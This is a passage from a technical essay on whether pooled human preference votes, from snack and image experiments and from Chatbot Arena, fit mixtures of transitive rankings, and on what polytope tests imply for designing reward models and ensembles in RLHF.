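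These rates may not carry over to judgments of text, because the researchers chose gambles that were likely to produce cycles. Tversky wrote that his experiments did not address whether preferences are transitive in general. When he tried three sets of gambles on another 36 students, 13 showed signs of the cyclic pattern with the original set. The number fell to six when he made the differences in probability larger, and to eight when he made the differences in prizes smaller.

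Rates can also change a lot when the gambles stay the same. For the triple of X, Y and Z above, the estimated share of the main cycle was 51% in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment but 2% in Birnbaum's. The participants and the display differed, and Birnbaum used a single draw to determine both payoffs, which makes them easier to compare. He suggests that the design may have led some people to adopt cyclic strategies. Five of his participants usually took the safer gamble even when the other was at least as good in every outcome.

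Cycles might be rarer with language model answers than with gambles, because the answers differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else, and nobody has arranged them in small steps that trade one quality against another. But a rater who ignores small differences in accuracy and chooses by style instead would follow the same kind of rule as Tversky's participant 4, and could produce the same kind of cycle.

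Müller-Trede and colleagues provide somewhat closer evidence from an experiment on options with unfamiliar attributes or missing information. Birnbaum reports that five of the 22 people had significant cycles under the true-and-error model, the same five whose choices had violated the triangle inequality. Here too, though, the researchers had designed the options to produce cycles.

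## Reanalyses of pooled votes on snacks and images

Si applied the polytope test to existing votes on snack foods and distorted images, which had not been chosen to produce cycles. In both data sets, nearly all the pooled votes were consistent with a mix of rankings.

### Seventeen snacks

John Clithero published an experiment in 2018 in which 31 people chose which of two snacks they would rather eat at the end of the session. Each person judged all 136 pairs of 17 snacks once, making 4,216 choices in total.

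Si pooled these choices and checked all 680 triples of snacks. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in 41.8% of them, the moderate version in 10.7% and the weak version in 4.0%. But no triple violated the triangle inequalities, and the pooled choice proportions for every set of four or five snacks lay within the corresponding polytope.

One violation of the strong version involves KitKat, M&M's and Fruit Snacks. KitKat beat M&M's by 26 votes to 5, and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks by 18 to 13. The strong version therefore requires KitKat to beat Fruit Snacks by at least 26 to 5, but it won by only 19 to 12. Si shows that disagreement alone could produce these votes. For example, 18 people might rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks, while 12 put Fruit Snacks first (seven of them with KitKat second) and one ranks them KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's. Another possible explanation is that people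 find chocolate and fruit hard to compare.

Another triple forms a majority cycle. M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each with 18 of 31 votes, or 58.1%. The triangle sum is 54/31, or about 1.74, well below the limit of 2. These 31 people could produce the votes without a single error:

| Ranking | People |
|---|---|
| M&M's, Fruit Snacks, Reese's | 8 |
| Fruit Snacks, Reese's, M&M's | 8 |
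| Reese's, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 7 |
| M&M's, Reese's, Fruit Snacks | 3 |
| Reese's, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3 |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, Reese's | 2 |

Si explains the same votes with Condorcet's three equal groups, whose members pick the snack they prefer with probability 0.87. This fits the votes if 0.87 applies only to snacks next to each other in a person's ranking and nobody picks their last choice over their first. If people were equally likely to err on every pair, the probability would have to be 0.74.

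The cycle may also be due to chance in sampling. If the population were evenly divided on a pair, the votes would split 18 to 13 or more unevenly almost half the time. Si concludes that comparison difficulty alone can't explain this triple, but that is true only if the population's majorities also form a cycle.

### Evidence of disagreement from a second task

Clithero also asked the same people whether they preferred each snack to 3 Musketeers, another candy, and repeated every question ten times. For Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 people never changed their answers:

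| Fruit Snacks over 3 Musketeers? | M&M's over 3 Musketeers? | People |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Always no | 9 |
| Always no | Always yes | 6 |
| Always yes | Always yes | 7 |
| Always no | Always no | 4 |
| Any other answers | | 5 |

If the people in the first two rows have transitive preferences, nine prefer Fruit Snacks to M&M's and six prefer M&M's to Fruit Snacks. Si also used the answers from this task to test the hypothesis that everyone shares the same preferences, and rejected it (p < 0.001).

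So these people do disagree, and most of them answer consistently, at least about these two snacks. But this task can't reveal cycles, because 3 Musketeers is one of the two options in every question. It also doesn't rule out that some pairs are harder to compare than others. Everyone judged every pair in the main task, so one could look for cycles in each person's answers, but with only one answer per pair it would be hard to tell cyclic preferences from errors.

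### Distorted images

Prashnani and colleagues collected the second data set for a 2018 paper on predicting how similar two images look to people. They made 15 distorted versions of each of 40 reference images, using blur, noise, rotation and other changes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a reference image with two versions of it and picked the version that looked more like the reference.

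Each image has 16 versions, including the original, which make 120 pairs per image and 4,800 in all. Each pair has 40 votes. Prashnani and colleagues gave every version a single score and modeled the votes with a logistic function of the difference between scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The public data don't identify the raters.

The table gives the share of sets that satisfy each condition in the two experiments, and the share that would do so if every combination of rates were equally likely:

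| Options | Data | Strong transitivity | Moderate | Weak | Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Snacks | 58% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| 3 | Images | 70% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 3 | Random rates | 25% | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | Snacks | 14% | 68% | 87% | 100% |
| 4 | Images | 30% | 88% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 4 | Random rates | 0.8% | 9% | 38% | 25% |
| 5 | Snacks | 1% | 42% | 74% | 100% |
| 5 | Images | 7% | 75% | 93% | 99.3% |
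| 5 | Random rates | 0.002% | 0.5% | 12% | 5% |

Si suggests that differences in how people perceive the images may be enough to explain the votes. However, identical noisy raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model would also produce vote rates inside the polytope, and the study has no second task to show that the raters disagree. Passing is also nearly automatic for the three in 16 triples that include the original image, because that image presumably wins nearly every vote. If it wins all of them, the triangle sum is 1 plus the rate for the remaining pair, so the sum can't fall outside the limits.

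Sampling error could explain many of the violations of strong transitivity. If all raters were indifferent among three options, chance alone would produce a violation in about three quarters of samples. Violations are also common when the options differ. If the true rates followed the Bradley-Terry model, with 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.69 for A over C, about 40% of samples with 40 votes per pair would violate strong transitivity. The percentages for larger sets exaggerate the problem, because a set of five contains ten triples and fails if any one of them does.

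### The split-sample rejections

About 0.1% of the 22,400 image triples fell outside the polytope, as did 0.3% of the sets of four and 0.7% of the sets of five. Si's split-sample test, which uses half of the votes to find failing sets and the other half to test them, rejected one triple, 13 sets of four and 66 sets of five at the 5% level.

Only one of these 80 rejections is of a triple, and it may account for all the others. A set of four or five options can fail only if one of its triples does, and each triple belongs to 13 sets of four versions of the same image and to 78 sets of five.

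That triple could be a false alarm. About 20 triples lay outside the polytope in the full data, and the first half of the votes probably produced at least that many candidates, because sampling error is larger with fewer votes. Testing 20 triples at the 5% level can produce one false rejection on average, so a single rejection is weak evidence that any triple truly violates the inequalities. Without rater identities, one also can't split the votes by rater or check whether a few people supplied many of the votes on the rejected triple.

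However, the procedure would miss most moderate violations. With 20 votes per pair in each half and shares near 0.7, a triangle sum has to reach about 2.29 to be significant. A triple with a true sum of 2.15 would have about an 18% chance of failing in the first half and being significant in the second. For that chance to reach 80%, the true sum would have to be about 2.4.

### Could 31 or 40 votes per pair reveal a moderate violation?

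If someone picked a single triple with a true sum of 2.15 in advance and tested it on all 40 votes per pair, the chance of a significant result would be about one in three. With 31 independent votes per pair, it would be about 28%. In the snack experiment, the chance could be higher or lower than that, because the same people judged all three pairs.

Widespread violations would be much easier to detect. Even with 40 votes per pair, a triple with a true sum of 2.15 would usually have an observed sum above 2. Only about 0.1% of the image triples were outside the polytope, so probably not many more than that have true sums this high. None of the 680 snack triples failed, which also suggests that violations are not widespread, although these triples overlap heavily. A few moderate violations could have gone undetected in either data set, but hundreds probably could not.

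The perfect pass rate in the main task doesn't tell us whether the raters are transitive. If the 31 people in the snack experiment had flipped a coin for every choice, a quarter of their response patterns would have been cycles, but each triple would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. We would therefore expect fewer than one failure in all 680 triples. More generally, the triangle inequalities always hold when all three rates are between one third and two thirds. The second task, unlike the pass rate in the main task, shows that people weren't flipping coins when they compared snacks with 3 Musketeers.

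The observed votes also fit inside the polytope for every set of up to five snacks, but this doesn't guarantee that one mix of rankings fits all 17. Column generation should make it possible to test all 17 snacks, or all 16 versions of an image, at once.

### Comparing the fit with that of other models

Si argues that disagreement explains the data better than comparison difficulty does. In both experiments and at all three set sizes, the polytope allows fewer random rates than weak stochastic transitivity does but fits more of the real data.

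The comparison is less clear with moderate stochastic transitivity, which corresponds to requiring that the difficulty of choosing between two options behave like a distance. A measure that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 subtracts a model's pass rate on random data from its pass rate on real data. On this measure, moderate transitivity scores higher than the polytope for three snacks (39 percentage points to 33), three images (47 to 33) and four images (79 to 75). The polytope scores higher for four snacks and for five options of either kind.

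Even these scores may understate the support for moderate transitivity. Sampling error often makes the observed shares violate it when the underlying rates satisfy it, whereas shares sampled from rates well inside the polytope usually stay inside.

Random rates are also a fairly undemanding benchmark. They are often nearly unanimous on one pair and evenly split on the next, with no relation between the two, and few real crowds would vote that way. A 5% pass rate for random rates on five options therefore overstates how demanding the polytope is for realistic votes.

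### Win rates from elections, jokes and a video game

Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues (2022), in *RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests*, took tables of win rates from earlier research and searched for the mix of rankings that fit each table with the smallest average error across all pairs. They reproduced the election data exactly, and the average error in the other data sets was at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

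However, much of this close fit came from how the data were constructed. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) explain in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that the elections and a set of joke ratings called Jester were originally rankings, which researchers had converted into pairwise comparisons. If every voter ranks every candidate, the pooled rates must lie in the polytope. Even so, in one election with 13 candidates, they counted 18 majority cycles among the 286 triples.

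The remaining data set comes from the results of 25,000 matches between 35 characters in the video game *Super Street Fighter IV*, rather than from rankings. Of its 6,545 triples, 476 are cycles. Almanza and colleagues found a mix of rankings with an average error on the order of 1/35² (roughly 0.0008) and confirmed that no mix does better. The win rates are therefore slightly outside the polytope. But with an average of 42 matches per pair, chance would shift a typical win rate by about 0.08, so this error is no evidence that the true rates are outside.

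The average error can also be small when the error in one triple is large. Over the game's 595 pairs, an average error of 0.0008 adds up to almost 0.5, which is enough for one triple to have a triangle sum of nearly 2.5 if all the other pairs fit perfectly.

The results of these matches depended on how well players used the characters and how well the characters' abilities worked against each other, not on anyone's ranking of them. A mix of rankings can therefore come very close to reproducing votes or win rates even when no rankings produced them.

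### Choices from larger menus

The fit tends to get worse when people choose from more than two options. Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates*, extended the search to menus of up to five options. In two data sets on travel choices in San Francisco, mixes of rankings fit the choices from pairs exactly but not those from larger menus. Even in the worst case, matching the data would have required changing less than half a percent of choices in an average menu.

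A clearer failure came from a large online experiment in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018), which randomly varied the options people could choose from and how much effort it took to consider them. The standard random utility model, which here means a mix of rankings over all available options, could not explain the population's choices.

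A model in which people have different preferences but consider only some options explained the choices well. The effort required affected which options they considered but not their preferences. Someone with a transitive ranking can thus violate the standard model by overlooking their favorite. For example, if adding a third option makes people overlook their first choice more often, their second choice may become more popular. A mix of rankings alone can't produce this, because a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones.

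The British households that Youmbi studied also chose among many options, and a population model that allows nontransitive preferences fit their spending better than random utility did. Neither result contradicts the close fits for snacks and images, because a mix of rankings can fail to fit in more ways when people choose from larger menus. People are also less likely to overlook an option when there are only two.

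## What language-model preference data can and cannot show

In Clithero's snack experiment, all 31 people judged every pair of the same 17 snacks. Data sets of votes on language-model answers rarely have this structure. They are far larger, but most have only one or two votes on each pair of answers, or use a format in which cycles cannot occur.

To test the answers to one prompt, researchers need votes on every pair among at least three answers. If one of the three pairs has no votes, some rate for it will always satisfy the triangle inequalities. Researchers also need to assign raters to pairs at random and collect many votes per pair, roughly 170 for a good chance of detecting a true triangle sum of 2.15. They can calculate the sum without knowing who cast which vote, but they need rater identities to see the response patterns that distinguish disagreement between raters from errors and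 cycles.

### One vote per pair, or one ranking per person

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that usually only one labeler judges each comparison, because a second would double the cost. Every observed vote share is then 0 or 1. If one labeler picks A over B, another picks B over C and another picks C over A, the observed triangle sum is 3. This is weak evidence against transitive raters, since three people drawn at random from Condorcet's groups would produce a cycle a third of the time.

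With enough prompts, one could count how often such cycles occur. Suppose a different randomly drawn rater judges each pair. The probability that the three votes on a prompt form a cycle in either direction is

$$p_{12}\,p_{23}\,p_{31}+(1-p_{12})(1-p_{23})(1-p_{31}) \;\le\; 1-S+\frac{S^2}{3}$$

where p₁₂ is short for p(1,2). When S is between 1 and 2, the right side is at most 1/3. If cycles occurred on clearly more than a third of prompts, transitive raters could therefore not explain all the votes. This test is weak, because a prompt with one clearly better answer produces few cycles. Even raters who flipped coins would produce them on only a quarter of prompts.

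Other formats rule out cycles in advance. When one of OpenAI's contractors ranked nine outputs, the ranking became 36 pairwise votes that could not form a cycle. Ratings also prevent cycles, because numbers on a single scale always form a ranking, possibly with ties.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million preferences between long answers to questions. Almost all of them come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where nobody compared the answers directly. A later comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. Three comments can't form a cycle under this rule because the preferred comment always has the higher score, so these labels would pass the test even if every reader had cyclic preferences.

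Jahan and colleagues looked for cycles in the verdicts of language models acting as judges. They found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. They give no such figure for people.

MT-Bench, a set of 80 test prompts, has direct human votes on several answers to the same prompt. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,689 of these votes on the first answers of six models. Six answers make 15 pairs per prompt, or 1,200 pairs in all, so the average pair has 1.4 votes. That is far too few for the test, as are MultiPref's four votes per comparison. Combining the MT-Bench votes across prompts would give about 113 votes per pair of models, but the test would then compare models instead of answers.

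No one appears to have published a polytope test of human votes on language-model answers. The closest test is in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which uses a linear program to check whether choices among seven moral principles fit a mix of the 5,040 possible rankings, but language models made the choices in its 60 data sets. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also studies models' choices and reports significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Those violations rule out a single score with independent, identically distributed noise, but a mix of rankings could still produce them.

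### When the options are models

Chatbot Arena, a public website, has far more votes per pair. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". A release from August 2024 contains about 1.8 million votes on 129 models. Because visitors write their own prompts, the pooled rate for two models averages over many prompts as well as many voters.

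This averaging can't cause a failure by itself. Suppose all 129 models answer the prompt on every visit, although the site shows only two of the answers. If the voter would rank all the answers consistently, that ranking also ranks the models for that visit. Under random assignment, p(i,j) is the share of visits on which model i's answer ranks above model j's. The pooled rates are therefore a mix of linear orders, one for each visit rather than one for each person.

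Differences between prompts can still produce a majority cycle among the models. Suppose all voters rank the models A-B-C for code, B-C-A for poems and C-A-B for legal questions, and each kind of prompt is equally common. The pooled rates are then the same as for Condorcet's groups, with a triangle sum of 2.

Random sampling of answers can produce a cycle even with a single prompt. Suppose all voters would give each possible answer the same score, and each model is equally likely to produce any of its three answers:

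| Model | Scores of its possible answers |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. The majorities therefore form a cycle, even though the voters agree about every answer and make no mistakes. The triangle sum is 15/9, or about 1.67, so the rates pass the test.

The data would fail the test only if some voters' opinion of an answer depended on the answer shown next to it, or if random assignment broke down. For example, a voter might notice a false claim only when the other answer contradicts it. Such a voter has no fixed ranking of the answers, even during a single visit.

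A pass for models is weak evidence about the answers to any one prompt, because failures in opposite directions cancel. If three models had a triangle sum of 2.6 on half of the prompts and 0.4 on the other half, the pooled sum would be 1.5, the value at the center of the polytope. Such failures probably largely cancel across thousands of different prompts.

### Who votes on which matchup

Arena chooses which models a visitor compares, and it shows some matchups more often than others. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) report in *Ranking Unraveled* that matches per model ranged from 954 to 30,416 in an earlier release with 57 models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that OpenAI's or Google's models had up to 34% of daily matches, about ten times the highest share for a provider such as Allen AI. They also found that Arena had silently removed 205 of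 243 public models. If Arena removed one model before adding another, the data contain no votes comparing the two.

Arena's organizers have described a method that uses past votes to pick the next matchup. But *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) points out that they have not published the rule they used to pick the matchups for the 1.8 million votes.

Unequal vote counts only make some rates less precise. But if preferences or prompts change over time and different matchups are common in different periods, the pooled data can fail the test even if every voter is consistent, as in the earlier example of drifting preferences.

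Voters did become more likely to judge both answers bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

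But the stronger model's share of decisive votes, those for one answer over the other, showed no trend in 2024. This is reassuring because the polytope test depends only on which answer people prefer. The lack of a trend doesn't rule out opposite shifts that cancel across pairs, or a change in the kinds of prompts each matchup receives.

Dropping undecided votes can make the data fail the test, as in the earlier example of ties. Counting them as half a vote for each side avoids this if voters call ties consistently. Arena identifies voters by their internet addresses, so it may count one person as several voters or several people as one.

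Uneven vote counts also rule out some other methods. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* describes a test that can positively confirm that there are no majority cycles, but it requires the same number of votes on every pair. The paper leaves unequal vote counts and missing pairs for future work.

### Why votes between related models are more decisive

Chatbot Arena votes do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) found a "cyclic component" in the human votes that is too large for sampling error to explain. A cyclic component means that the log-odds around some loops of models do not add up to zero, which they would if each model had a single score. It can exist without a majority cycle. For example, if A beats B in 90% of votes and B beats C in 90%, the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C in 98.8%. A rate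 of 95% would contribute to the cyclic component, but the triangle sum would be 1.85, which is still below the limit of 2 for transitive raters.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a more specific pattern. They allowed the effect of a score difference to vary with how closely two models are related:

$$\log\frac{p(i,j)}{p(j,i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)$$

Here s is a model's score, and k is 1 for unrelated models. When k is above 1, votes are more decisive than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The main estimates use 1.14 million decisive votes from the 2024 release, and a smaller release from 2025 points the same way:

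| Relation between the two models | k, 2024 release | 95% interval | k, 2025 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.24 |
| Different sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.15 |
| Different generations from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against other models imply only 60.3%.

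A mix of rankings can easily produce this pattern. Suppose A2 is a slightly improved version of A1, and B is an unrelated model. All voters rank the models A2-A1-B on half of the prompts and B-A2-A1 on the other half. A1 and A2 each beat B half the time, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those results alone would give all three the same score, even though A2 beats A1 every time.

In real data, ratings of answers from related models seem to be correlated. Bakshi and colleagues examined PRISM, a data set in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Ratings of two versions of a model had a correlation of 0.50 after adjustments, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models.

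The multipliers are also too similar to violate the triangle inequalities. In Si's terms, 1/k is the comparison difficulty of a pair. It is 1 for unrelated models and about 0.73 for versions of one model, so the difficulties of any two pairs add up to at least about 1.46, which is more than the difficulty of any single pair. Comparison difficulty therefore behaves like a distance, which implies moderate stochastic transitivity and keeps every triangle sum between 1 and 2.

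For larger sets of models, one can use a model called the nested logit, in which related options share part of their random utility. It reproduces the formula above and is a random utility model in the broad sense if k is at least 1 and never falls as models become more closely related. The 2024 estimates meet this condition, so the fitted rates lie inside the polytope for any number of models. (In 2025, the estimate for different sizes was slightly below the one for different generations, but the difference is well within sampling error.)

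Bakshi and colleagues also tried models with hundreds of parameters, including one that allows cycles. On held-out votes, they improved the average prediction loss by at most 0.02% over plain Bradley-Terry, and they did worse on pairs of language models they had not seen. Cycles among language models, if they exist, are apparently too small or too rare to help predict votes. Daynauth and colleagues also found no statistically significant inconsistency in their 244,978 matches, but their test counts majority cycles and does not check whether the data lie in the polytope.

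None of this directly tests the observed rates. Many Arena pairs have enough votes for a direct test, and column generation could search for a mix of transitive raters that fits them while ignoring pairs without votes. But if it found none, the result would be hard to interpret without knowing how matchups were chosen. The votes also can't show why related models are judged more decisively. Similar answers may be easier to compare, or voters may disagree about qualities that related models share. Each Arena prompt receives only one vote, so researchers can't check whether different people would choose differently between the same two answers.

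### Inconsistent ratings are not cycles

Some data sets contain repeated judgments by the same person. In *Position*, a paper about whether human feedback reflects real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings (20%) were inconsistent. In 44 inconsistencies, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical, and the two ratings differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

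In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. The similarity threshold was lower there, and some prompts differed in meaning. Among pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% had ratings more than 30 points apart. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

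These people's ratings are unstable but can't reveal a cycle, because each time someone rates the same three answers, the numbers give a ranking, even if every number has changed. Choices that follow such ratings would therefore be a mix of linear orders.

Errors in pairwise votes can also vary from pair to pair. For example, a rater might judge A against B and B against C by accuracy, but be distracted by C's style when comparing it with A. Data on ratings show that raters waver, but not whether such errors are uneven enough to make the pooled data fail the consistency test.

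### A collection plan

An experiment to separate disagreement, errors and cycles could use 20 prompts with three fixed answers each. Each of 400 randomly recruited people would judge all three pairs for every prompt twice, making 120 judgments over several sessions. The total of 48,000 judgments would be less than 3% of the number of votes in the 2024 Arena release.

Four hundred independent votes per pair would give better than an 80% chance of detecting a triangle sum of 2.15 on a given prompt, even after a Bonferroni correction for 20 prompts. The repeated response patterns would be more informative, however. Take the three crowds described earlier, which have identical pooled rates (2/3, 2/3 and 1/5 around the cycle). On a single prompt we would expect:

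| Crowd of 400 | Answers that change on repetition | People with a cycle in the first round | People with the same cycle in both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical noisy raters, with independent choices | 40% | 71 | 6 |
| Error-free raters who disagree | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly cyclic raters, without errors | 0% | 213 | 213 |

Real crowds will be a mix of these, so researchers would fit Birnbaum's true-and-error model, with a separate error rate for each pair. Smaller groups of cyclic raters should also be detectable. If everyone had a stable ranking and a 10% error rate, only about three of the 400 raters would give the same cycle twice. If a tenth of them instead had cyclic preferences, with the same error rate, about 24 would.

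Several details would help rule out other explanations:

- **Order and position.** The software should randomize the order of the questions and swap the sides of the two answers in the second round. Someone who always picks the left answer would then reverse every choice.
- **Time between rounds.** Half of the raters could repeat the questions later the same day and half a week later. More reversals after a week would suggest that preferences drift, although raters may also remember their earlier choices better on the same day.
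- **Wording.** A few prompts could appear again in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this as a check on whether people respond to the content or to the phrasing.
- **Choice of answers.** For ten prompts, the answers could be random samples from one model, to estimate how common cycles are in ordinary data. For the other ten, researchers could write answers that trade accuracy for style in small steps, as Tversky's gambles traded the chance of winning for a larger prize.
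- **Rankings and ratings.** These should come after both rounds, because they may change people's later choices, as perhaps happened in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment.

Researchers should also report results for all raters before excluding inconsistent ones. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter changes whose preferences the data represent, as well as the amount of noise in the data.

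## What the test can tell a designer of reward models

The test uses how often raters prefer each answer to each of the others to narrow down the reward models that could reproduce these rates. If the rates fit the Bradley-Terry model, one score per answer is enough. If they don't fit it but lie inside the linear ordering polytope, a population of reward functions that rank the answers differently can reproduce them. If they lie outside the polytope, no such population can, so the developer needs a model that predicts each pair directly, or better data if the failure came from biased assignment, screen positions or drift.

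Many developers care less about the exact rates than about which answer most people prefer. The polytope test doesn't show whether a single reward can get this right, as five sets of rates illustrate:

| p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(C,A) | Triangle sum | Bradley-Terry fits the rates | One score per answer matches every majority | A population of reward functions fits the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
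| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/5 | 1.53 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 2.2 | No | No | No |

A model of pairs can reproduce the rates in all five rows. Condorcet's rates, in the third row, pass the test, but no single reward can match their majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. The rates in the fourth row fail the test, but a reward that ranks the answers A-B-C agrees with every majority, so a developer who only wants the most popular answer could still use a single reward.

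Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove the general rule that, if no pair is tied, a reward can give the higher score to the majority's preferred answer in every pair exactly when there is no majority cycle. Without a cycle, one answer must beat all the rest, because otherwise one could keep moving from each answer to one that beats it until some answer came up twice, which would close a cycle. That answer gets the highest score, and the same argument then applies to the remaining answers. Any longer majority cycle also contains a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough to determine whether such a reward exists, though not whether the data lie in the polytope.

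For three answers, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of all possible mixes of the six rankings produce a majority cycle. They also prove that with a fixed panel of three or more labelers, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, and they conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

But the proof assumes that labelers draw their rankings from the top down, as in the earlier construction for the Bradley-Terry model. Under that assumption, a single reward would represent the whole population perfectly, and the cycles appear because a small panel's votes differ by chance from the population's rates. The theorem is a good reason to distrust majority cycles in small panels, but it doesn't show that large populations have them.

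### Ensembles of reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues developed a design for populations that disagree, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. It uses several reward functions r₁ to r_k, with weights α that add up to 1. On each pair, every function votes for the answer it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the weighted votes match the raters':

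$$p(i,j)=\sum_{m=1}^{k}\alpha_m\,\mathbf 1\big[r_m(i)>r_m(j)\big]$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

For a finite set of answers to one prompt, a perfectly calibrated ensemble of reward functions exists if and only if the preference rates lie in the polytope. Each reward function without ties ranks the answers in a linear order, so replacing each function with its ranking and adding up the weights of identical rankings gives a mix of linear orders with the same preference rates. Conversely, any mix of linear orders can be turned into an ensemble by replacing each order with a reward function that produces it, such as one that gives n points to the top answer, n − 1 to the next, and so on.

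Even when no mix of transitive raters could produce the observed rates, an ensemble of reward models may come close to them. If the triangle sum is 2.2, the three predicted rates have to be too low by 0.2 in total, or about 0.07 each. With only four votes per pair, chance would typically shift an observed rate by more than 0.2, so a developer with this little data would not notice the difference.

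A reward model also has to score answers to many prompts. If the rates for each prompt lie in that prompt's polytope, a single ensemble can match all of them, provided its functions are flexible enough. But the votes may not determine which opinions belong together. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the shorter answer to one prompt and 70% prefer the shorter answer to another. Two quite different ensembles fit:

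| Answer preferred for the first prompt | Answer preferred for the second prompt | Weight if tastes carry over | Weight if the prompts are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Shorter | 60% | 42% |
| Shorter | Longer | 0% | 18% |
| Longer | Shorter | 10% | 28% |
| Longer | Longer | 30% | 12% |

Only raters who judged both prompts could show which is right. A function in a calibrated ensemble may therefore combine opinions that no person holds together.

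Approximate calibration doesn't require many functions. If a designer draws k raters at random and weights their rankings equally, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, so the root-mean-square error is at most 10 percentage points.

In practice, developers don't know the raters' rankings, so Halpern and colleagues train the functions one at a time. The first learns to predict the vote shares. Each later one learns to predict the current ensemble's errors, after which the researchers readjust all the weights. They trained eight reward models on each of four data sets. Three contain human votes: MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries, with an average of 3.5 to 7.6 annotators per pair. The fourth, PersonalLLM, has ten model-generated scores instead of human raters.

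On held-out prompts in all four data sets, ensembles of two to four functions had a lower squared error than any single function could achieve. The improvement tapered off at around six functions. However, each single function in this comparison casts a yes-or-no vote. If 60% of raters prefer an answer, such a function's best prediction is 100%, which gives a squared error of 0.16. A Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% exactly with a score difference of about 0.41. The experiment therefore shows that a few functions represent disagreement better than one yes-or-no vote does, but not that they predict vote shares better than Bradley-Terry probabilities do.

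### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young use held-out data to compare a single set of Bradley-Terry scores with a mixture whose components each have their own scores and some chance of answering at random. Random answers and Bradley-Terry choices both lie inside the polytope, so every such mixture does too.

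Seven language models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. In most cases, the mixture fitted to four fifths of the pairs predicted choices on the rest at least as well as a single set of scores, with or without random answers. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and for questions about which isotope has the longer half-life.

They also fitted the mixture to human votes from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. The three components had weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.57 components. This number would be 3 if the weights were equal, and it falls as they become more uneven. The largest component represents a tendency to spare children and pregnant women, and the second a tendency to spare doctors and executives. But the comparison on held-out choices covers only the language models, so it is unclear whether the mixture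 would also predict human votes better.

Several components don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. Four of the seven language models had an effective number above two when judging which of two cities has more people, a question with a correct answer. One of them, DeepSeek-R1 14B, ranked Denver third among 50 cities in two of its components and 41st in its largest. An ensemble trained on votes about facts could treat a common mistake as a point of view and preserve it.

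### Output in proportion to first choices

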